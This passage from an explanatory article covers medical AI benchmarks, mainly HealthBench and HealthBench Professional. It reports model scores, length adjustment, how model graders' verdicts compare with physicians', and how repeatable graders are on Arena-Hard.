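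A behaviour can be hard to recognise even when physicians agree that it matters. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of these 34 criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). By majority vote, 70% were normative, while the individual models classified between 71% and 91% that way. Physicians have also graded answers against the criteria, so researchers can compare the grader's verdicts with theirs.

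Scores on Consensus are much higher than on the full benchmark. The seven models in OpenAI's chart scored between 82.6 and 92.8. OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra all have length-adjusted scores between 94.4 and 96.3, and the newest does not have the highest. The subset can still identify a model that lacks basic skills, but it no longer ranks the leading ones well.

### HealthBench Professional

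In April 2026 OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, along with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The users in the benchmark's conversations are all clinicians, who might ask for help with a diagnosis, a referral letter or a literature search.

| | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2025 | April 2026 |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 525 |
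| Physicians involved | 262 | 190 |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort |
| Main score | originally raw | length-adjusted |

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, describes how OpenAI built the benchmark of the same name. Some physicians used ChatGPT for Clinicians for their normal clinical, academic and research work. Others red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it fail, and their conversations make up about a third of the final benchmark. The physician who held a conversation also wrote its rubric and rated it from 1 to 7. A second physician checked whether the task was realistic and difficult and the rubric sound, and a final review settled anything still unclear. At least three physicians considered each task. As in the original benchmark, the model writes the next reply. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a system of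 several medical AI agents, the clinician has already sent a second message in 115 of the 525 tasks, for instance to refine the question.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful behaviour. For its main comparisons, OpenAI had models answer each task eight times and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky answer. It then multiplied the average by 100. Other papers have adopted the same procedure, including the length adjustment. One of them is *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical benchmarks.

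OpenAI chose the 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates by stratified sampling, which means dividing the candidates into groups and deciding how many to take from each. It favoured difficult conversations, which are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the candidates.

This leaves room for future models to improve, but readers can learn little from a score about how a model performs in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 overall and 69.0 on tasks typical of physicians' normal work. Both figures are average rubric scores, so 69.0 does not mean that 69% of the answers were safe.

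The selection may also affect comparisons between companies. Physicians rated difficulty by looking at how OpenAI's models answered, which OpenMFM lists as a limitation. Tasks that an OpenAI model failed were more likely to be included than tasks that only a competitor's model would have failed. This probably makes the benchmark somewhat harder for the OpenAI models that produced those answers than for other models. Some of the failures will also have been bad luck, so the same model would tend to do better on a second attempt without having improved.

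OpenAI wrote the scoring procedure, supplies the grader and sells several of the models being compared. *MDIA* warns of this conflict of interest and recommends treating the results as technical evidence, not as a substitute for clinical trials. OpenAI has published the dataset, so outsiders can at least inspect the tasks and rerun the grading.

The launch results show how much a score can depend on the software around a model:

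| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 256 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All 525 tasks | 525 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The clinical version leads by 10.9 points overall. Writing and documentation account for about 8 of those points, because it scored an average of 29.5 points higher on those tasks, which make up 142 of the 525. The two versions were level on care consultation, which comes closest to medical reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that it is unclear how much of the overall difference comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

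Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from the lowest tested setting to the highest also increased its score by 5.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the answer-length setting. That is more than the gap between many competing models.

### Scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below shows OpenAI models' scores out of 100 on both benchmarks. The GPT-3.5 Turbo score is the original figure that Inspect Evals cites, and those for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come from OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra supply the rest. Answer length is the average number of characters per answer on the original HealthBench.

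| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, length-adjusted | Answer length | Professional, raw | Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | – | – | – | – |
| o1 | 41.8 | – | – | – | – |
| o3 | 59.8 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 2,645 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
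| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 2,275 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

Scores on the original benchmark doubled from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and almost doubled again to o3. Raw scores peaked with GPT-5.1 and then fell. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has a lower raw score than o3, which is more than a year older. If the grader stayed the same, someone who compared only these two scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at answering health questions.

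The main reason is probably length. GPT-5.1's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra's, and GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score in the table but the lowest adjusted score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score, only 0.6 points above GPT-5's. The pattern is similar on HealthBench Hard, where the raw score fell from 41.6 for GPT-5 to 34.2 for GPT-6 Astra, while the adjusted score rose from 34.7 to 36.6.

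Differences this small are close to the noise. When Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations, the standard error (the typical error from the choice of conversations) was about 2 points. A full run has twenty times as many conversations, so its standard error would be about 4.5 times smaller, or a little under half a point. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.9 points either side of a score, so the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would just overlap.

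OpenAI's explanation is that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, a level above which grading errors and inconsistent criteria hide any further improvement. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on it have predicted gains on other, internal tests much better, though outsiders cannot check those tests. On the adjusted scale, every model since GPT-5 except GPT-5.1 falls between 54 and 58.3. This fits a ceiling, but it would also be expected if the newer models had not improved on these conversations. Raw scores have no ceiling at 57, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored above 63 with longer answers.

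On HealthBench Professional, the raw score rose by 17.2 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and the adjusted score rose by 18.5. Answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers cannot explain the gain. The confidence intervals are wider because there are only 525 tasks, perhaps 3 points either side, but both increases are far larger than that.

The largest single gain, 8.7 adjusted points, came with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, less than three months after the benchmark's release. Even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, scored 55.7, ahead of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports similarly large gains on its internal health tests, which would suggest that the models improved on more than this benchmark.

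The GPT-6 Astra figures are corrected. OpenAI published the system card on September 3 and revised the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. Scores from the first version of the card have the same model and benchmark names but are out of date.

There are fewer figures for other companies' models, and most come from OpenAI. At the launch of HealthBench Professional, The Decoder listed adjusted scores of 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and answers that physicians wrote scored 43.7. The 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to support a ranking.

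In December 2025, Inspect Evals independently compared models on 250 conversations from the original benchmark, using the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the grader. The raw scores were 50.5 for o3, 50.2 for GPT-5.1, 44.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores can be compared with each other but not with those from OpenAI's own test, in which o3 scored 59.8.

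## How closely graders agree with people, and what limits that agreement

Anyone can test a HealthBench grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the 34 criteria of HealthBench Consensus. The result depends heavily on how agreement is measured.

### Three measures of agreement

**Raw agreement** is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. The physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

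**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each assigned its usual share of "met" verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly. For the grader that always returns "met", raw agreement and chance agreement are both 0.77, so kappa is 0.

**Macro-F1**, the measure HealthBench uses, scores the two verdicts separately and averages the results. For each verdict:

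F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + grader only + physicians only)

For "met", "both" is the number of items that the grader and the physicians marked as met, and the other two terms count the items that only one of them marked as met. On 100 items, the grader that always marks "met" scores 154/177, or 0.87, for "met" and 0 for "not met", for an average of 0.44.

| Grader, on 77 met and 23 unmet items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
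|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 77% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Recognises 70 of the met and 11 of the unmet items | 81% | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The last grader has some ability to grade, but its raw agreement is only four points higher than the first grader's. A macro-F1 of 0.71 also looks less impressive given that guessing by coin flip scores 0.46.

Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is very rare. Suppose two physicians each mark 99 of 100 items as met, but disagree about which item is unmet. They agree on 98% of the items, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its results for this reason.

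The same raw agreement can correspond to very different kappas, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, the source of the claim that graders agree with people over 80% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 85% but a kappa of only 0.51. Those figures imply a chance agreement of 69%, so one verdict must have been far more common than the others. With two equally common verdicts, 85% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

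### HealthBench's grader against physicians

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709. The last grader in the table above would get the same score even though it misses 12 of the 23 unmet items, but other mixtures of errors also give 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, macro-F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the items. Counting each conflict as a split between two physicians gives a raw agreement of 77.5%, a kappa of about 0.37 and a macro-F1 of about 0.68. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is therefore roughly the same as the physicians'.

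One overall figure can hide opposite kinds of error. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested five candidate graders for evaluating a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using 6,853 of HealthBench's physician-labelled items. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, and they marked 85.2% of these as met. The last two columns are calculated from Ren's percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two "recognised" columns.

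| Grader | Raw agreement | Met items recognised | Unmet items recognised | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% | 0.68 |
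| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% | 0.64 |

GPT-5 agrees with physicians less often than a grader that reads nothing would. But it recognised 82% of the unmet items, while Llama 4 Maverick wrongly marked more than half of them as met. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing a grader by balanced accuracy, which does not depend on how common each verdict is, and GPT-5 ties for first place on that measure. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians', at 3.8 points below theirs, compared with almost 19 points below for GPT-5.

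Inspect Evals also tested three small graders on the physician-labelled items and found no statistically significant difference between them, so it kept GPT-4o mini as its default. The graders could still differ in the way Ren's table shows, where two graders with the same macro-F1 correctly identify different shares of the unmet items.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in the full set of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. A statistical model divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts:

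| Source of variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Case | 81.8% | everything else |

Leaving out the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient physicians are evidently not the main cause of the disputes.

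The 81.8% of variance includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because the statistical model has no separate term for the answer. If two physicians differ on 22.5% of cases, disagreement makes up roughly three fifths of the total variance.

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, mostly without success. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variance in disputes. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a predictor based on the full text of each case did no better than chance.

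Missing information was the clearest cause they found. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | In dispute | Odds of dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

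(Odds compare disputed with undisputed cases, here 28 to 72 against about 13 to 87.)

Hard medical questions do not divide physicians more than easy ones. Physicians grading an answer don't have to decide how to treat a patient, so when the evidence is mixed, they can all agree that a good answer should mention this. They can still disagree about how a model should handle missing information. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age. If the model replies "check the dose for your child's weight", one physician might accept this as dealing with the missing detail, while another might insist that the model ask the child's age.

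Benchmark designers could avoid some disputes by adding the missing details. However, the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variance in disputes, and designers deliberately omit details from conversations that test whether a model asks for them. These context-seeking conversations had the highest share of disputes, 30%.

Some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. None of them judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of it does. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

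### Is agreeing as well as a physician good enough?

Two graders with the same rate of agreement can make different kinds of errors. If a physician is too strict on some answers and too lenient on others, the errors largely cancel over thousands of verdicts, but a model grader's errors may all go in the same direction. This weakens a common argument for trusting HealthBench's grader, which is that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

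*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes/no criteria each. Two groups of physicians, 135 people in all, separately judged 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, agreed with the physicians almost as closely as the two groups agreed with each other, with an average macro-F1 of 0.759 compared with 0.772. But it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%, so its scores would be about 14 to 17 points lower than theirs.

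Agreement between the physicians also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. A grader's agreement with physicians on one model's answers may therefore not carry over to another's.

Physicians' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. If two physicians are each right 86% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on only 76% of items. A perfect grader would agree with either of them 86% of the time, and with the majority of three such physicians about 95% of the time. HealthBench rarely has such a majority, because exactly two physicians judged 94% of its cases, and two who disagree leave no majority.

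*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians judged the same answers separately and agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. The research team, including physicians, then settled the disagreements. Against these settled verdicts, nine grader configurations had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851. The higher scores don't show that the graders are better than a physician, because the physicians were scored against each other and the graders against verdicts with fewer errors. By the calculation above, each physician may have been right about 86% of the time, slightly more often than the best grader.

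The standard for accepting a grader can also be lenient. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 answers, and a grader was acceptable if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores. A grader could therefore be accepted even if two of the three physicians scored higher.

An average over many criteria can also hide poor agreement on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The graders' overall kappas with clinicians ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. For single criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

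If a rubric is bad, the score can still be wrong even when the grader and a physician agree completely on which criteria an answer meets. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they fixed came from the original HealthBench, not from translation or differences between countries. In one case the rubric deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice. In another it both awarded seven points and deducted ten for telling the patient to stop a medication.

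Training a grader on physicians' verdicts can improve its agreement with physicians. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 verdicts, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.826. The macro-F1 between the two groups of physicians was 0.772. The test used answers from models that were not in the training data, but the cases may not have been new.

### Rating scales and yes/no criteria

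Physicians would probably disagree even more if they had to give marks out of five. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that replaced rating scales with detailed yes/no questions for judging health advice. Agreement between raters rose significantly. Answering every question took too long, so the researchers used a language model to remove those that did not apply to a given answer. This cut the time by more than half and made the method faster than the rating scales.

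The automatic grader also detected differences in quality more reliably with yes/no questions than with rating scales. The researchers had a model answer health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, once with their full data and once without key blood results. With yes/no questions, the grader consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without the blood results. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

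Splitting a judgment into parts does not always bring the result closer to an expert's, however. RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared several ways of having models grade open-ended work that experts had already scored. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, report the average gap between the grader's score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

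| Task | Whole rubric in one call | Rubric split into parts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Harmful replies by chatbots | 9.8% | 23.5% | – |
| Ordering DNA through software | 3.8% | 8.6% | – |

For the essays and the harmful replies, a model wrote the smaller criteria, and a program set their weights using artificial examples. The experts had given only overall scores, so the weighted total could differ from theirs even if every verdict was correct. For the biology questions, experts had listed the required items, and checking these one by one helped GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not the larger models.

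Dev and colleagues found that the grader was significantly more accurate than non-experts on the essays but not on the biology questions, after adjusting for differences between individual graders. Each task had only three non-experts, administrative assistants for the essays and research assistants for biology, and matching them is a much lower standard than matching experts.

### Strong graders can fail on single criteria

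Even a yes/no question about a single criterion can be hard to answer. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 judgments about whether an answer met one criterion, such as keeping to a required format or staying in character. Four models first graded each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and items on which they now agreed went into an easy set. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Items on which those two agreed went into a hard set.

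On the hard set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 63.1% and GPT-5.1 72.3%. The highest score was o3's 84.8%, but o3 had helped create the answer key. On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a grader errs in normal use, because the researchers had removed the clearest cases. The answer key also has errors. When two people checked 160 of its labels, they agreed with 85% of them. Still, the results on the hard set show that a grader with good average accuracy can be close to guessing on difficult criteria, which may be the ones that distinguish the best models.

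Pan and colleagues' results support HealthBench's practice of grading each criterion in a separate call. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it graded one criterion per call and 70.4% when it graded the whole list at once. This is compatible with RAND's finding because Pan and colleagues checked each verdict against its own label, while RAND compared the total with an expert's overall score.

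Having the grader write out its reasons before the verdict also helped, by about seven points for GPT-4.1. In Hisada and colleagues' newer test, however, the best grader was Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on lowered its F1 score from 0.851 to between 0.820 and 0.825.

### When the grader does not know the answer

A grader can catch a factual error only if it has learned the fact or can find it in the material it receives. HealthBench's physicians supply some of this knowledge in the criteria they write, but not all of it. To apply "Recommends aspirin before a scan", the grader only has to look for the recommendation, but to apply "Makes up clinical information", it has to determine which of the answer's statements are true.

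Arena-Hard doesn't give its grader a reference answer. The grader writes its own answer first, and if that answer is wrong, it may prefer a model that made the same mistake. Research on factual questions suggests this risk is real. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that graders without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers too readily. Graders with a reference may reject correct answers that the reference leaves out.

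Graders do not always follow a reference either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to follow them, but the graders often relied on what they had learned in training instead. A grader that does this could also overrule a physician's correct criterion when it reflects local practice or a recent guideline.

Disagreement between model graders and people is more obvious in specialist work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam for deciding public procurement appeals. The models' average accuracy on the written judgment was below 40%, and another model's marks for the work differed substantially from the human examiners'. The exam does not show how much of that difference came from missing legal knowledge.

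### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

A grader can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank models much as they do. The 2024 validation of Arena-Hard measured only agreement on rankings, so its 98.6% is not comparable to a kappa or to GPT-4.1's 0.709.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems, each with a human vote. The median kappa of five graders was only 0.217. For rankings, the study used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The median was 0.667, so the median grader put 6 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the voters. Two graders reversed only 2 pairs, but another reversed 15, almost as many as a random ranking would. The median tau fell short of the 0.8 threshold that the researchers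 had set before collecting the data.

Rankings can be better than verdicts because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer model X to the baseline on 60% of prompts and model Y on 50%. If the grader reverses a random 30% of these verdicts, the expected win rates are:

X: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

Y: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%

X still leads, by 4 points instead of 10, and with enough prompts the order will be clear. But suppose Y writes longer answers and the grader likes length. It now reverses only 20% of Y's wins but 40% of its losses:

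Y: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%

The grader still agrees with people on 70% of Y's comparisons, but it now ranks Y above X. More prompts would only make the wrong order look more certain. Adding graders does not help if they share an error. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the majority vote of all five graders reversed 4 pairs, more than the best single graders did.

An error that affects every model equally can leave the ranking intact while making the scores wrong. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. For a conversation about chest pain that came from Brazil, the translated rubric gave nine points for telling the user to call Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models earned those points, but 48 gave Japan's number, 119, and earned the points under the adapted rubric. Claude Opus 5.5's answer scored 0.51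 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. Across the whole benchmark, the two versions ranked the models similarly, with a tau of 0.817. But when the grader judged identical answers under both versions, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 7.3% of the unchanged ones.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines mathematically when an imperfect grader can still identify the correct ranking of models. With two possible grades, such as met and not met, the grader only needs to make errors at the same rates for every model. With three or more grades, that is not enough. Suppose one model always writes mediocre answers, while another writes good and bad ones in equal numbers. A grader that rates mediocre answers almost as highly as good ones will rank the first model higher, and a grader that rates them almost as low as bad ones will rank the second higher, even if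 each grader treats both models the same way.

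## How much verdicts change when the grading is repeated or altered

Grading the same answers twice measures a grader's repeatability without human labels. In October 2026 Yorke did this for Arena-Hard v2.0, then altered the grader's instructions to see how many more verdicts would change.

The study used the 500 hard prompts and two fixed sets of answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from the baseline model, o3-mini. Yorke chose GPT-4.1 mini because its published win rate is 48.6%, and a nearly even contest makes changes of winner easy to see. The grader was one fixed version of GPT-4.1 with temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one. Hosted models can still vary at this setting. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) suspects that the cause is tiny rounding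 differences that depend on which other requests the provider's computers are processing at the same time.

Yorke converted the two verdicts on each prompt, one for each order of the answers, to numbers from −2 (o3-mini significantly better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini significantly better) and averaged them. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. Yorke then converted the average over all prompts to a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level. Arena-Hard's own weighting, which counts strong preferences three times, led to the same conclusions.

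### The same grading, run again

With the standard instructions, three runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome from one run to another.

The score hardly moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs it shifted by 1.2 points, although 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's. If all 105 had moved one step in the same direction, for instance from a tie to a slight preference in both orders, the score would have shifted by about five points.

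Most of these prompts moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of all prompts went from a win to a loss or the reverse. If the grader calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers one answer in the other, the scoring rule counts the average of 0.5 as a win. Counting such cases as ties lowers the share of changed outcomes from 21.2% to 19.3%.

The changes were concentrated on prompts where the grader had only a weak preference, as measured in a separate run:

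| Average verdict, in either direction | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 (significantly better in both orders) | 5.5% |

Some of these prompts may have no real winner. In one example, both models gave the same correct solution to a trigonometric equation, but the grader picked a winner anyway, and its choice depended on the instructions.

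### Changing the instructions or the grader

Yorke varied three parts of the instructions: whether the criteria were Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first, whether the grader reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict, and whether the prompt had no introduction or a sentence describing it as a coding task. Yorke ran each of the eight resulting sets of instructions twice, and the standard set a third time, for a total of 17 runs.

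Some outcomes change on any rerun, so a raw count would exaggerate the effect of new instructions. Yorke therefore subtracted the average of the two rerun rates. For the verdict-only instructions, this gives 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points.

| Change to the standard instructions | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Changed when the new instructions were rerun | Excess, in points |
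|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the prompt a coding task | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Puts accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Asks for the verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Puts accuracy first and asks for the verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

Asking the grader for a verdict without an explanation had by far the largest effect, mainly because the grader then called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. The winner reversed on only 4.0% of prompts. The missing explanation may not be the only cause, since the shorter instructions also dropped the steps in which the grader writes its own answer and corrects mistakes.

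The verdict-only grader was also the most repeatable, but that doesn't show its verdicts were correct, since a grader that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* describes two graders in commercial use that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the position of the answers.

Instructions that put accuracy first barely changed the score but changed more outcomes than a rerun did, so two sets of instructions can give the same total even when individual outcomes differ. The coding description had no clear effect on the 253 coding prompts. Its effect came mainly from the 247 mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

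In an earlier round in May, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with other graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, about twice as many as changed when GPT-4.1 repeated the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the score by 4.0 points. Each of these graders ran only once and with somewhat different settings, so the figures are rougher than those from October.

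None of this shows which verdicts were right, but Yorke could check one programming prompt by running both models' programs on the three worked examples it came with. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. In May the standard grader called the failing program the clear winner. It preferred the working program when given the accuracy-first criteria, and also when the standard grading was repeated in August. Gemini and Claude preferred the working program too.

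### What reruns do to a ranking

When many models have similar scores, a one-point change can alter a model's rank. In the three standard runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, based on Arena-Hard's official scoring and its published results for the other 27.

Ayyagari had four graders compare ten models with the baseline model on Arena-Hard v0.1 and make each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts. The rate was 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdict changed on one comparison in eight, and two runs disagreed on those about 40% of the time. Its verdict never changed on the rest.

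These rates are much lower than 21.2%, probably partly because GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini were almost level, whereas most of the ten models should easily beat a baseline from March 2023. Each outcome in Yorke's study also combines two verdicts, and either can change.

With Gemini as the grader, the top three and the top five each contained the same models in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models in the top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but the models in its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

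The choice of prompts added more uncertainty than the reruns did. A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours, and Gemini's results could not reliably order six of them. Ayyagari calculated that even with perfectly repeatable graders, five to seven of the nine pairs would remain uncertain, because another 500 prompts could reverse their order. Switching graders reordered between about 3 and 13 of the 45 pairs of models. However, a length limit had cut off some answers, and graders may have differed in how they treated these.

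### Why HealthBench scores differ between graders

On HealthBench, scores for the same model can differ by far more than a few points. Inspect Evals, whose grader was GPT-4o mini, compared its results with the published ones:

| Model | Benchmark | Conversations | Inspect Evals | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HealthBench | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | HealthBench | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
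| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HealthBench | 250 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench | 250 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| o3 | HealthBench | 250 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HealthBench Hard | 250 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| o1 | HealthBench Hard | 250 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench Hard | 250 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

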